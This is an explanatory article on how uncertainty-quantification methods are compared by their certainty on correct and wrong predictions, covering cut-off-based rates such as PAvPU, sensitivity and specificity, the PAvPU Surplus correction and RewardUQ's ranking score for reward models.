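# Comparing uncertainty methods by how certain they are on correct and wrong predictions

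## Predictions, uncertainty scores and the four possible outcomes

In machine learning, *uncertainty quantification* means estimating how likely each of a model's predictions is to be wrong. A *prediction* here is any output that someone can mark as correct or wrong, such as a diagnosis from a scan, the answer to a factual question, or a guess at which of two texts a reader will prefer. An *uncertainty method* gives each prediction a score for how uncertain the model is about it. *Confidence* is the same score reversed, so high confidence means low uncertainty. *Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are correct.

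Accuracy describes a model's performance over a whole test, while an uncertainty score is meant to describe a single prediction. Two models may both answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but if only one of them gives high uncertainty on its 20 mistakes, it can be far more useful because the user knows to check those answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty uncertainty methods for language models alone. The natural standard for choosing among methods is that a model should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. Comparing methods by this standard requires several decisions, and some of them change which method ranks first.

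### Where the numbers come from

The simplest uncertainty score comes from the model's own predicted probabilities. A classifier, which picks one of a fixed set of labels, gives each label a probability, and the uncertainty is one minus the largest probability. A second source is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. The more their outputs differ, the higher the uncertainty. With a language model, one can also ask the same question several times and measure how much the sampled answers vary in meaning, or ask the model to write its confidence, say 85 out of 100, next to its answer.

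Uncertainty methods use different scales, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. Kang and colleagues point out that some methods give values between 0 and 1, while others give negative numbers with no lower limit. Some methods also rate the question rather than the answer, so they give the same uncertainty whichever answer the model produces.

### No true value to compare with

Engineers can't check a model's uncertainty against a more accurate instrument, as they can with a thermometer. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the lack of true values for uncertainty among the field's open problems, and Chen, Da and colleagues were still asking in *Position* (2026) who defines how uncertain a model should be on a given case.

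For classifiers it is possible at least to write down the missing quantity. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, define it as

φ(x) = P(Y ≠ ŷ(x) | X = x),

where x is the input, ŷ(x) the model's label for it and Y the true label. In words, φ(x) is the chance that the model's label is wrong among all cases that look exactly like x. The trouble is that a test set normally contains x once, with one label. That label turns the prediction into a 0 or a 1, right or wrong, when φ(x) might be 0.07. Even this definition is a choice. Pignet and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of uncertainty, and they offer a second candidate: how little probability the model gives to the label that would have been the best possible guess.

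So correctness stands in for the true value. This works tolerably well over many predictions. If φ(x) is 0.07 for each of a thousand cases, about 70 of those predictions will be wrong, and a method that gave all thousand a low uncertainty was right to do so, even though it was certain and wrong 70 times. None of those 70 errors can be counted against the method on its own, because a single 0 or 1 gives almost no information about a probability. This is a problem for a doctor, who wants to know about one particular patient. The 2021 survey also criticizes the existing measures for rating a method over a whole test set without rating individual decisions.

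The lack of a true value matters more because the methods agree so little with one another. Chen and colleagues applied three methods to one language model's answers on a set of science questions and listed the 10% of cases that each method rated most uncertain. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarities ranged from 0.08 to 0.22. For lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.08 means that the two share about 15% of their cases, while two lists drawn at random would share 10% on average. There is no way to tell from the scores alone which list is right.

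Chen and colleagues argue from this and related evidence that most uncertainty methods for language models measure how consistent the model is with itself, and that a model can be consistently wrong. This seems a fair criticism of the methods. If anything, it is a reason to keep using correctness to compare them, since the correctness label is the only part of the comparison that is supposed to come from outside the model.

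Questions with several right answers are a partial exception. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) estimates the correct distribution of answers to such questions from counts of how often the relevant facts occur together. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so a well-informed model should give these answers probabilities of about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The paper then measures the model's ignorance directly, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between this reference distribution and the model's own. When only one answer is right, the divergence equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that answer.

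The exercise exposed a weakness in methods that measure variation. A model that spreads its answers over heat, fuel and oxygen in the right proportions gets a high uncertainty score, even though it has nothing left to learn about the question. On questions of this kind, the methods did little better than chance. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes a similar way to build a reference, using several human annotations of each item. But both approaches require extra resources and only estimate how split the right answer is. Most test sets also have a single reference answer per question, so uncertainty methods are still usually evaluated against correctness.

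### The cut-off and the four outcomes

People who receive an uncertainty score usually have to make a yes-or-no decision based on it. A *cut-off* is the value of the score that divides predictions into certain and uncertain. Since each prediction is also either correct or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | certain and correct | uncertain and correct |
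| **Wrong** | certain and wrong | uncertain and wrong |

Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Evaluation of Deep Uncertainty Predictions for COVID-19 Detection*, drew up this table for models that read chest X-rays. The two desirable outcomes are certain and correct, and uncertain and wrong.

Sometimes the cut-off is less visible. *RewardUQ* (2026) is a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, which give a text a numerical reward and which developers use to train language models towards the texts people like. A reward model's prediction is correct if, of two texts, the one that people preferred gets the higher reward. For each text the method supplies a reward r and an uncertainty u; in an ensemble these are the mean and the standard deviation of the members' rewards. The interval from r − βu to r + βu then expresses the doubt about the reward, with β a positive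 number that the researcher picks. The prediction counts as certain if the two texts' intervals do not overlap, which comes to

|r₁ − r₂| > β(u₁ + u₂).

β acts as the cut-off here. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.2 and uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.3, the gap between the rewards is 0.8. At β = 1 the right-hand side is 0.5, which is less than the gap, so the prediction is certain. At β = 2 the right-hand side is 1.0, which is more than the gap, so the same prediction is uncertain.

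Moving the cut-off shifts predictions between the certain and uncertain columns of the table, but never between the correct and wrong rows, so accuracy stays the same. A more generous cut-off can add predictions to the certain column but never remove them, and those it adds usually include some errors.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) summarises a Dutch breast-cancer screening study in which a model gave each mammogram a score for the probability of cancer and a separate uncertainty score. The model alone would have missed invasive tumours in two women, but its uncertainty scores were 0.86 and 0.98, above the cut-off, so radiologists would have read the images anyway. These two predictions were uncertain and wrong. The prediction for a third woman, aged 52, was certain and wrong, with an uncertainty score of 0.57. Hers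 was the only cancer found at screening that the hybrid strategy would have missed.

### What the two failures cost

The third woman's case shows why certain and wrong is usually the worst of the four outcomes: nothing prompts anyone to check the prediction. Asgharnezhad and colleagues call it "the worst outcome" without qualification. They call uncertain and correct a "fortunate" outcome, but that is too generous, because someone either spends time checking a correct prediction or discards it.

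Two experiments with people measured the effects of both failures. In the first, from *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played 60 rounds in which they judged whether a simulated question-answering system was right, given its displayed confidence, and bet up to 10 cents on each judgement. After ten rounds of sensible confidence, one group saw five confident wrong answers and another saw five unconfident correct ones, and then the sensible rounds resumed. From then on, a control group that saw only sensible confidence earned 5.2 cents a round, compared with 4.0 for the group that had seen confident errors and 4.2 for the group that had seen unconfident correct answers. Trust, measured by bet size, fell further after the confident errors, but the two failures reduced earnings by nearly the same amount.

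The second experiment supports the same conclusion. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Only the displayed confidence differed between groups, averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when the displayed confidence matched the AI's accuracy of 70%. It rose by 7.2 points with the overconfident AI (80%), because people accepted more wrong advice, and by 6.5 points with the underconfident AI (60%), because they rejected more correct advice.

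So on these tasks, too much doubt was about as bad as too little, but misplacing a city does no harm. Being certain and wrong becomes the worst outcome when acting on an error does much more harm than checking a correct answer, as when missing a tumour is compared with taking a second look at a healthy scan. This is true in most of the settings for which people build uncertainty methods, but no uncertainty score measures whether it is true in a given setting.

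### Two reports on the same predictions

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 80 correct and 20 wrong. Two reports, A and B, mark each prediction as certain or uncertain.

**Report A**

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| **Wrong** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 66 | 34 | 100 |

**Report B**

| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
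| **Wrong** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | 84 | 16 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% for both A and B because the predictions are the same. B is certain on 12 more correct predictions than A, and on 6 more wrong ones. Whether that makes B better depends on how many certain correct answers one is willing to give up to avoid one certain mistake, and people can reasonably differ on that. We also can't tell from the tables whether A and B come from two uncertainty methods or from one method with two different cut-offs. Relaxing A's cut-off until 84 predictions count as certain could produce exactly B.

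### Three uses

The effect of marking a prediction as uncertain depends on what happens to it next. One possibility is to *withhold the answer*. Under A the user would get 66 answers, 6 of them wrong, and under B 84 answers, 12 of them wrong. Real systems differ far more than this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. One declined to answer 52% of them, got 22% right and 26% wrong; the other declined 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The second model is slightly ahead on accuracy. Some test makers have begun to take points off for wrong answers, as Artificial Analysis does in its knowledge test *AA-Omniscience*. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on that test, 68%, but comes third on the overall index with 46, against 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Results of this kind merge two of the four cells, uncertain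 and correct with uncertain and wrong, because nobody learns whether the withheld answers would have been correct.

Another option is to *send the case to a person*. The screening study tested this on 41,469 past mammograms, using half to set the cut-offs and half to test them. The model was certain on 38% of the exams and decided those alone, while two radiologists read each of the others. This scheme found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read every exam. When the model is uncertain but correct, radiologists do a reading they would have done anyway without the model, so caution does fairly little harm. A would send 34 cases in 100 to a person, and B would send 16.

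The last is *choosing what to label next*, which researchers call active learning. Reward models learn from pairs of texts that people have compared, and comparisons cost money, so developers look for the pairs that will teach the model most. *RewardUQ* lists this among the main reasons to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. If annotators label every uncertain prediction, they label 34 under A and find 14 of the model's errors, while under B they label 16 and find 8. They never see the predictions that are certain and wrong, and the model keeps making those mistakes.

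## Rates computed at one cut-off

A cut-off turns a list of uncertainty scores into four counts, and the simplest way to compare two methods is to compute rates from these counts. *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation* (Mukhoti and Gal, 2018) proposed three such rates, which researchers still use, often under other names.

### PAvPU and its two conditional rates

Mukhoti and Gal wanted a model to be right whenever it is certain. They asked less of uncertain predictions, which may turn out right or wrong. This gave them two conditional rates:

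accurate given certain = (certain and correct) ÷ (all certain)

uncertain given inaccurate = (uncertain and wrong) ÷ (all wrong)

Report A has a higher rate than report B on both measures. The share of certain predictions that are accurate is 60/66, or 0.91, for A and 72/84, or 0.86, for B. The share of inaccurate predictions that are uncertain is 14/20, or 0.70, for A and 8/20, or 0.40, for B.

Neither formula contains the predictions that are uncertain and correct, so a method can do very well on both rates by being uncertain about nearly everything. If it marked one correct prediction as certain and the other 99 as uncertain, both rates would be a perfect 1, and the method would be useless. Mukhoti and Gal's third measure, PAvPU (patch accuracy versus patch uncertainty), closes this gap:

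PAvPU = (certain and correct + uncertain and wrong) ÷ (all predictions)

The useless method scores 0.21 on PAvPU, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.80, so B is now ahead. PAvPU weights the two failures equally, and B has 20 in total, against 26 for A. This fits poorly with the idea that an uncertain prediction may be right or wrong, since every uncertain prediction that is right lowers the score.

The "patch" in the name comes from semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Uncertain pixels tend to lie together, so Mukhoti and Gal moved a 4 × 4 pixel window over each image and judged each patch as a whole. A patch counted as accurate if more than half of its pixels had the right label. It counted as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the average for the validation images, which the model had not seen in training.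 Outside image segmentation, the same formulas apply to single predictions.

Mukhoti and Gal compared three versions of one network on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The plain version processes each image once. *MC dropout* processes it many times with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and averages the results. *Concrete dropout* also learns during training how often to switch parts off. They measured uncertainty both as entropy, which is high when the averaged probabilities spread over many labels, and as mutual information, which is high when the repeated runs give different probabilities. Mutual information is always zero for the plain network because it processes each image only once.

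| Uncertainty score | Network | Accurate given certain | Uncertain given inaccurate | PAvPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Plain | 0.953 | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| Entropy | MC dropout | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.786 |
| Entropy | Concrete dropout | 0.991 | 0.914 | 0.803 |
| Mutual information | MC dropout | 0.963 | 0.672 | 0.827 |
| Mutual information | Concrete dropout | 0.967 | 0.707 | 0.853 |

With entropy as the score, both dropout networks did better than the plain network on every measure, which was the main result in 2018. The choice between entropy and mutual information is less clear, because in both dropout networks entropy gave better conditional rates but mutual information gave a better PAvPU.

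The MC dropout figures imply that about 9% of patches were inaccurate. With entropy, about 1% of all patches were certain and wrong, and 20% were uncertain and correct. With mutual information, the shares were about 3% and 14%. Per 100 patches, mutual information therefore gives about six fewer needless warnings than entropy but leaves about two more errors without a warning. That is a good trade if the two failures are equally bad, but for a self-driving car they surely aren't. *RewardUQ* includes an adjustable weight in its own score, which uses the same counts.

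Accurate given certain is also a poor measure to report alone, because it tends to be high whenever most predictions are right. Rumberger, Mais and Kainmueller (2020), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning for Instance Segmentation*, applied the measures to a model that outlined individual worms in microscope images. They left out patches that were background in both the prediction and the true labels. At a very low cut-off of 0.05, accurate given certain was 0.962, but uncertain given inaccurate was only 0.559, meaning that about 44% of the inaccurate patches were marked as certain.

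### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Asgharnezhad and colleagues named their rates after those used to evaluate classifiers and medical tests. A wrong prediction is the condition to detect, and high uncertainty counts as a positive result.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sensitivity | uncertain and wrong ÷ all wrong | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty specificity | certain and correct ÷ all correct | 0.75 | 0.90 |
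| Uncertainty precision | uncertain and wrong ÷ all uncertain | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty accuracy | (certain and correct + uncertain and wrong) ÷ all | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Uncertainty sensitivity is the same as uncertain given inaccurate, and uncertainty accuracy is PAvPU computed per prediction instead of per patch. *ChainUQ* (2026), which deals with language models, calls uncertainty accuracy just "accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the share of answers that are correct.

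Specificity is the share of correct predictions that nobody has to check. Precision is the share of checked predictions that are wrong, so it matters most to the person who checks them.

On the chest X-rays, with a cut-off of 0.3, the three methods scored as follows.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Uncertainty accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.833 | 0.704 | 0.119 | 71.2% |
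| Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.151 | 77.8% |
| Ensemble with MC dropout | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.194 | 76.3% |

Asgharnezhad and colleagues favoured the ensemble methods. The combined method has the best precision, but this may be because it made more errors. The published rates fit a test set of 131 images on which the ensemble made 6 errors and the combined method 9. A sensitivity of 0.833 would then mean that five of the ensemble's six errors were flagged as uncertain. When a model makes more errors, a prediction flagged as uncertain is more likely to be wrong, even if the uncertainty score is no better. For the same reason, precision is usually low for very accurate models, which make few errors.

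### Training a model on the counts

If PAvPU describes the behaviour people want, one could train a model to increase it. The difficulty is that training improves a network through many tiny adjustments, and a count stays the same until some prediction crosses the cut-off. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, replaced the counts with quantities that change smoothly. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label, and u the entropy of its prediction. The function tanh squeezes u into the range from 0 to 1. Each prediction then adds a fraction to the total for its outcome:

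| Outcome | Amount added |
|---|---|
| Certain and correct | p(1 − tanh u) |
| Uncertain and correct | p tanh u |
| Certain and wrong | (1 − p)(1 − tanh u) |
| Uncertain and wrong | (1 − p) tanh u |

The AvUC loss (for accuracy versus uncertainty calibration) is the negative logarithm of PAvPU, calculated from these four totals. It reaches zero when all correct predictions are certain and all wrong ones are uncertain. After the first few passes through the data, Krishnan and Tickoo set the cut-off halfway between the average uncertainties of the correct and wrong predictions, and add the AvUC loss to the model's ordinary training loss.

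The ordinary loss is still needed because the smooth version gives little weight to the worst errors. With two possible labels, a wrong prediction that counts as certain adds about 0.07 to the certain-and-wrong total if it was made with probability 0.9, but only 0.01 if it was made with probability 0.99.

The combination still worked well in Krishnan and Tickoo's tests. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, adding AvUC to a plain classifier reduced the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 4.6 to 3.4 percentage points. On the most heavily distorted photographs, the gap fell from 31.5 to 23.2 points. They also tried a version that covers many cut-offs instead of one, which gave similar results but needed more computation.

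### One score, two cut-offs

If A and B come from one score with two cut-offs, the cut-offs divide the 100 predictions into three groups, from least to most uncertain.

| Group | Predictions | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain in A and B | 66 | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| Certain only in B | 18 | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| Certain in neither | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Moving from A's cut-off to B's adds the middle group to the certain column, which raises PAvPU by 0.06. In general, relaxing the cut-off raises PAvPU whenever more than half of the newly certain predictions are correct, while the rate of uncertain given inaccurate can only fall or stay the same. A researcher who mistook A and B for two methods would report a real difference in scores, but it would be due to the cut-offs.

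This happens in practice too. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, compared ways of adjusting a classifier's probabilities and computed the four outcomes at five entropy cut-offs, from 0.2 to 0.6. Focal loss is a change to training that gives less weight to easy examples. Isotonic regression rescales the probabilities after training to match the observed share of correct predictions. Their own method, dual calibration, also lowers the confidence of predictions that look unreliable. To balance the two failures, they took the square root of sensitivity times specificity. On CIFAR-10, with one of their two networks, this balanced score (out of 100) was:

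| Method | Cut-off 0.2 | Cut-off 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 84.0 | 72.0 |
| Dual calibration | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 80.9 | 78.3 |
| No adjustment | 66.1 | 82.2 |

Focal loss drops from first place at a cut-off of 0.2 to last at 0.4, while the unadjusted model rises from last to first. The main reason is that the same cut-off counts a different share of each method's predictions as certain. At 0.2, the focal-loss model was certain on 75% of its predictions and the unadjusted model on only 40%. At 0.4, the unadjusted model was certain on 71%, and 1.0% of all its predictions were certain and wrong, very close to the focal-loss model's 1.2% at 0.2. Most of the large gap at 0.2 disappears when the two models are certain on similar numbers of predictions.

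There is no agreed way to choose the cut-off. Mukhoti and Gal used the average uncertainty on validation data. A few extremely uncertain cases can raise that average considerably, so two methods that rank predictions in the same order may still mark different numbers of them as certain. *UA-Net* (2026), on image segmentation, tries cut-offs in steps of 0.01 on validation data and keeps the one with the best harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity. This at least gives each method a cut-off suited to its own scale. Gharoun and colleagues suggest 0.5 as the best compromise in their results, but they chose it after seeing those results, and they report that their own method has its clearest advantage at that cut-off.

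A fairer comparison gives each method the same number of certain predictions. *Re-thinking Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Ma, Rai and colleagues, 2024) uses the median uncertainty as the cut-off, which in principle makes a model certain on half of its patches. If two methods score the same predictions and mark equally many as certain, any one of the four counts determines the other three, so all the rates must put the same method first. A different method may come first when the share of certain predictions changes, so many researchers prefer measures that cover all cut-offs, such as AUROC.

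### High scores without useful uncertainty

Matching the number of certain predictions doesn't solve the problem when models differ in accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always certain has an uninformative uncertainty score, yet its PAvPU is 0.95, far above the 0.74 and 0.80 of A and B. Its accuracy given certain is also 0.95, and its specificity is 1. Only its sensitivity of 0 shows that the score is uninformative.

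Mukhoti and Gal noted that PAvPU equals the share of accurate patches when every patch is marked certain, a useful baseline that few comparisons report. In the running example the baseline is 0.80, so B does no better than a method that marks everything as certain, and A does worse. PAvPU exceeds the baseline only if more than half of the uncertain predictions are wrong, which means uncertainty precision is above 0.5.

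Published methods often score below the accuracy of the underlying model. In the X-ray study, the best uncertainty accuracy at the cut-off of 0.3 was 77.8%, while the model was right on about 94% of images. In the Cityscapes experiment, about 91% of patches were accurate with MC dropout, but its PAvPU was 0.79 with entropy and 0.83 with mutual information. These uncertainty scores still have value, since they flagged most of the errors. PAvPU penalizes a needless warning as much as a missed error, and accurate models offer many more chances for needless warnings.

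The opposite mistake is also possible. In Gharoun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results with the same network, the focal-loss model had the highest uncertainty accuracy (91.4%) at a cut-off of 0.6, but it was certain on 72% of its errors. Gharoun and colleagues did not use uncertainty accuracy as their main measure because the many correct predictions dominate it.

Ma and colleagues criticise PAvPU for the same dependence on accuracy. They point out that even random uncertainty scores produce some patches that are accurate and certain, and how many depends on the model's accuracy. Their remedy, *PAvPU Surplus*, subtracts this chance agreement. If a is the share of accurate predictions and c the share of certain ones, their formula comes to

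Surplus = [PAvPU − (ca + (1 − c)(1 − a))] ÷ √(a(1 − a)).

The part in round brackets is the PAvPU expected if predictions were marked "certain" or "uncertain" at random. For A it is 0.596, so the Surplus is (0.74 − 0.596)/0.4, or 0.36. For B it is 0.704, and the Surplus is 0.24. The model that is always certain gets 0, as it should.

Ma and colleagues tested both measures on Cityscapes with eight segmentation networks. The clearest evidence for the correction comes from patches containing more than one kind of object. For the two networks they examined in detail, these patches had the highest PAvPU of any category, about 0.85, but a Surplus of almost zero, so the high PAvPU was chance agreement. Ma and colleagues also recommend separate results for each kind of object, since rare ones such as pedestrians tend to have higher uncertainty. With one cut-off for the whole image, a model that is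 uncertain about pedestrians can get a higher PAvPU by misclassifying them.

Surplus still depends partly on accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, even a method that is certain on every correct prediction and uncertain on every wrong one can score no more than 2√(a(1 − a)). This ceiling is 0.80 for a model that is 80% accurate and 0.44 for one that is 95% accurate. In Ma and colleagues' results, the network with the lowest segmentation accuracy had the highest Surplus, 0.31, and they suggest that smaller models may be better at uncertainty. The lower ceiling for accurate models could explain part of that pattern. Surplus is therefore safer for comparing uncertainty methods on the same predictions than for comparing different models. It also changes with the cut-off. If A and B come from the same score at different cut-offs, they still get 0.36 and 0.24. Ma and colleagues propose comparing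 the highest Surplus that each model reaches at any cut-off.

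## Scores that rank methods on accuracy and certainty together

Different rates computed at one cut-off often rank methods differently, so anyone choosing between methods needs a single number. PAvPU is one, but it always treats a wrong prediction made with certainty and a correct prediction made with uncertainty as equally bad. A *ranking score* combines the same counts with weights that the researcher can set. *RewardUQ* proposes one for reward models, in which a parameter α sets the balance between the weights. A simpler alternative, used in exams with negative marking, is to subtract a stated number of points for each wrong answer.

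### The formula and its two extremes

The rule that a reward model's prediction is certain if its two intervals do not overlap has a meaning in terms of probability. Reward models commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer text 1 to text 2 depends only on the gap between the rewards:

P(text 1 preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Rewards of 2.0 and 1.2 give a 69% probability that people prefer the first text. With uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.3 and β = 1, the smallest gap within the intervals is 0.3, which gives 57%. At β = 2 it is −0.2, which gives 45%, so people might prefer the second text. A prediction is certain when every gap within the intervals puts the same text ahead.

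The ranking score then combines the four outcomes:

Score = (certain and correct) ÷ (all correct + α × all wrong) − (certain and wrong) ÷ (all wrong + α × all correct)

The researcher picks α between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are certain minus the share of wrong predictions that are certain. *RewardUQ* notes that the score resembles Youden's index, a 1950 measure for rating diagnostic tests that adds sensitivity and specificity and subtracts 1. Youden's index computed from uncertainty sensitivity and specificity equals the score at α = 0. For report A, this is 0.70 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.45.

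At α = 1, both denominators equal the total number of predictions, so the score is the number of certain and correct predictions minus the number of certain and wrong ones, all divided by the total. This equals PAvPU minus the model's error rate. The error rate is the same for all uncertainty methods applied to the same predictions, so the score ranks those methods in the same order as PAvPU.

| α | Report A | Report B |
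|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/80 − 6/20 = 0.45 | 72/80 − 12/20 = 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 60/84 − 6/36 = 0.55 | 72/84 − 12/36 = 0.52 |
| 1 | 60/100 − 6/100 = 0.54 | 72/100 − 12/100 = 0.60 |

The order flips at α = 2/7, or about 0.29, so B would narrowly come first at 0.3. *RewardUQ* uses 0.2 as a good balance between confidence and accuracy and gives no further argument for that value.

### Different methods with equal scores

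Four counts with a fixed total can vary in three independent ways, so any single score gives some very different methods the same value. *RewardUQ* shows which methods tie, using made-up examples of 110 predictions. The table below compares these examples and adds their scores at the other values of α.

| Method | Certain, correct | Uncertain, correct | Certain, wrong | Uncertain, wrong | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
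|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Fewer errors | 42 | 63 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Certain more often | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Less accurate | 40 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Certain on every error | 48 | 52 | 10 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

At α = 0, the first three methods tie. Halving the number of errors from 10 to 5 does not raise the score, because errors affect it only through the share of them that are certain. Being certain more often does not raise it either, if the certain share rises equally among correct and wrong predictions. Yet a user who receives only the certain predictions would get 40 right and 2 wrong from the reference method, and 70 right and 5 wrong from the third.

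At α = 1, the reference method, which is right 91% of the time, ties with one that is right 44% of the time. The tie is defensible if nobody sees the uncertain predictions, since both methods then deliver 40 right answers and 2 wrong ones. It makes less sense if the person who takes over uses the uncertain predictions as a first guess. The method in the last row also ties, because its 8 extra certain and correct predictions offset its 8 extra certain mistakes, even though it marks none of its errors as uncertain.

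The compromise at α = 0.2 breaks all these ties, but it can lower a method's score when the method becomes more accurate. The method that is right 44% of the time scores 0.63, while the reference method scores 0.33. Yet correcting 52 of the less accurate method's uncertain errors, and changing nothing else, would turn it into the reference method. The score drops in this way at every α below 1, because each corrected answer that stays uncertain is one more correct prediction that the model should have been certain about. This is defensible in a pure measure of uncertainty, since the less accurate method separates its right answers from its wrong ones far better, but it is harder to defend in a score that is also meant to reward accuracy.

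Accuracy has the opposite effect on a model that is certain about everything, raising its score whenever α is above 0. At α = 0 such a model always scores 0, which is appropriate because its uncertainty doesn't separate correct predictions from wrong ones. At α = 1 it scores twice its accuracy minus 1, and *RewardUQ* gives this weakness as a reason for choosing a smaller α. But at α = 0.2 the model still scores 0.78 if it is right 95% of the time, and 0.40 if it is right 80% of the time. Report A, whose uncertainty scores flag 14 of 20 errors, gets only 0.55. To score above 0.78, a model that is right 80% of the time and certain on 72 of its 80 correct predictions could be certain on at most 2 of its 20 mistakes.

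### The price of a certain mistake

The behaviour of the score is easier to understand as a price. For a fixed set of predictions, the numbers of correct and wrong answers do not change, and the ranking score is proportional to

(certain and correct) − price × (certain and wrong),

where price = (all correct + α × all wrong) ÷ (all wrong + α × all correct).

The number of certain, correct predictions needed to make up for one certain mistake depends on both α and the model's accuracy.

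| Accuracy | Price at α = 0 | Price at α = 0.2 | Price at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The score penalizes each certain error more heavily when the model is more accurate, although *RewardUQ*'s description of the effect of accuracy seems to suggest the opposite. When accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the weight on the share of errors that are certain falls from 0.77 to 0.56. But the number of errors halves, so each one counts for twice as much of that share, which more than offsets the lower weight.

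This does no harm when comparing uncertainty methods on one model's predictions, because the penalty for a certain mistake is the same for all of them, but it's a problem when comparing models. At α = 0.2, one certain mistake offsets four certain, correct predictions for the 95% model and only 1.3 for the 60% model, even though a missed tumour does the same harm whichever model misses it. The range of penalties is also narrow. For a model that is right 80% of the time, no α between 0 and 1 makes a certain mistake offset more than four certain, correct predictions, and many medical users would want a much higher penalty.

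### Four methods tested on reward models

*RewardUQ* used the score at α = 0.2 to compare four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty.

| Method | How it computes the reward | Where the uncertainty comes from | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model | Spread of the 20 rewards | 2 |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 sets of add-on weights, spread through the language model | Spread of the 8 rewards | not stated |
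| Dropout | A language model trained directly on the preferences | Spread over 20 runs with random parts switched off | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model | How poorly the training texts cover this kind of text | 0.5 |

"Frozen" means that training leaves the language model unchanged and uses only its internal summary of each text. The dropout method has no separate reward output, so its reward for a text measures how much training raised the probability that the language model gives to that text. The Bayesian method keeps a range of plausible weights for its linear layer, and its uncertainty is high where these weights produce very different rewards. The tested version simplifies the formula to save computation, so its uncertainty depends on which texts people compared but not on which they preferred.

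The underlying language models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, which had no special preparation for the task, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and the dropout method used only models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

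In the first of two stages, the researchers searched over settings such as the learning rate for each method, using about 62,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They tried 27 combinations for the head ensemble and the dropout method, and 9 for the other two. Before ranking the combinations, they discarded any with poor calibration. The expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies) could be no more than 0.05. A second limit, 0.01, applied to cases in which the observed frequency fell outside the predicted range. Wide intervals pass this second check easily, so it guards against too much certainty but not too little. From the remaining combinations, they chose the one with the highest ranking score.

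The final test used RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The researchers averaged each of the four outcomes across these categories and computed the ranking score from the averages, so each category counted equally. They also repeated the training on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it scored lower than the head ensemble when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model affected scores more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with a Skywork model than with a plain Qwen 3 model. With plain Qwen 3, they scored lower than the adapter ensemble and the dropout method, which can adjust the language model. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which usually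 started from general-purpose models, could have done better with a model already trained to predict preferences.

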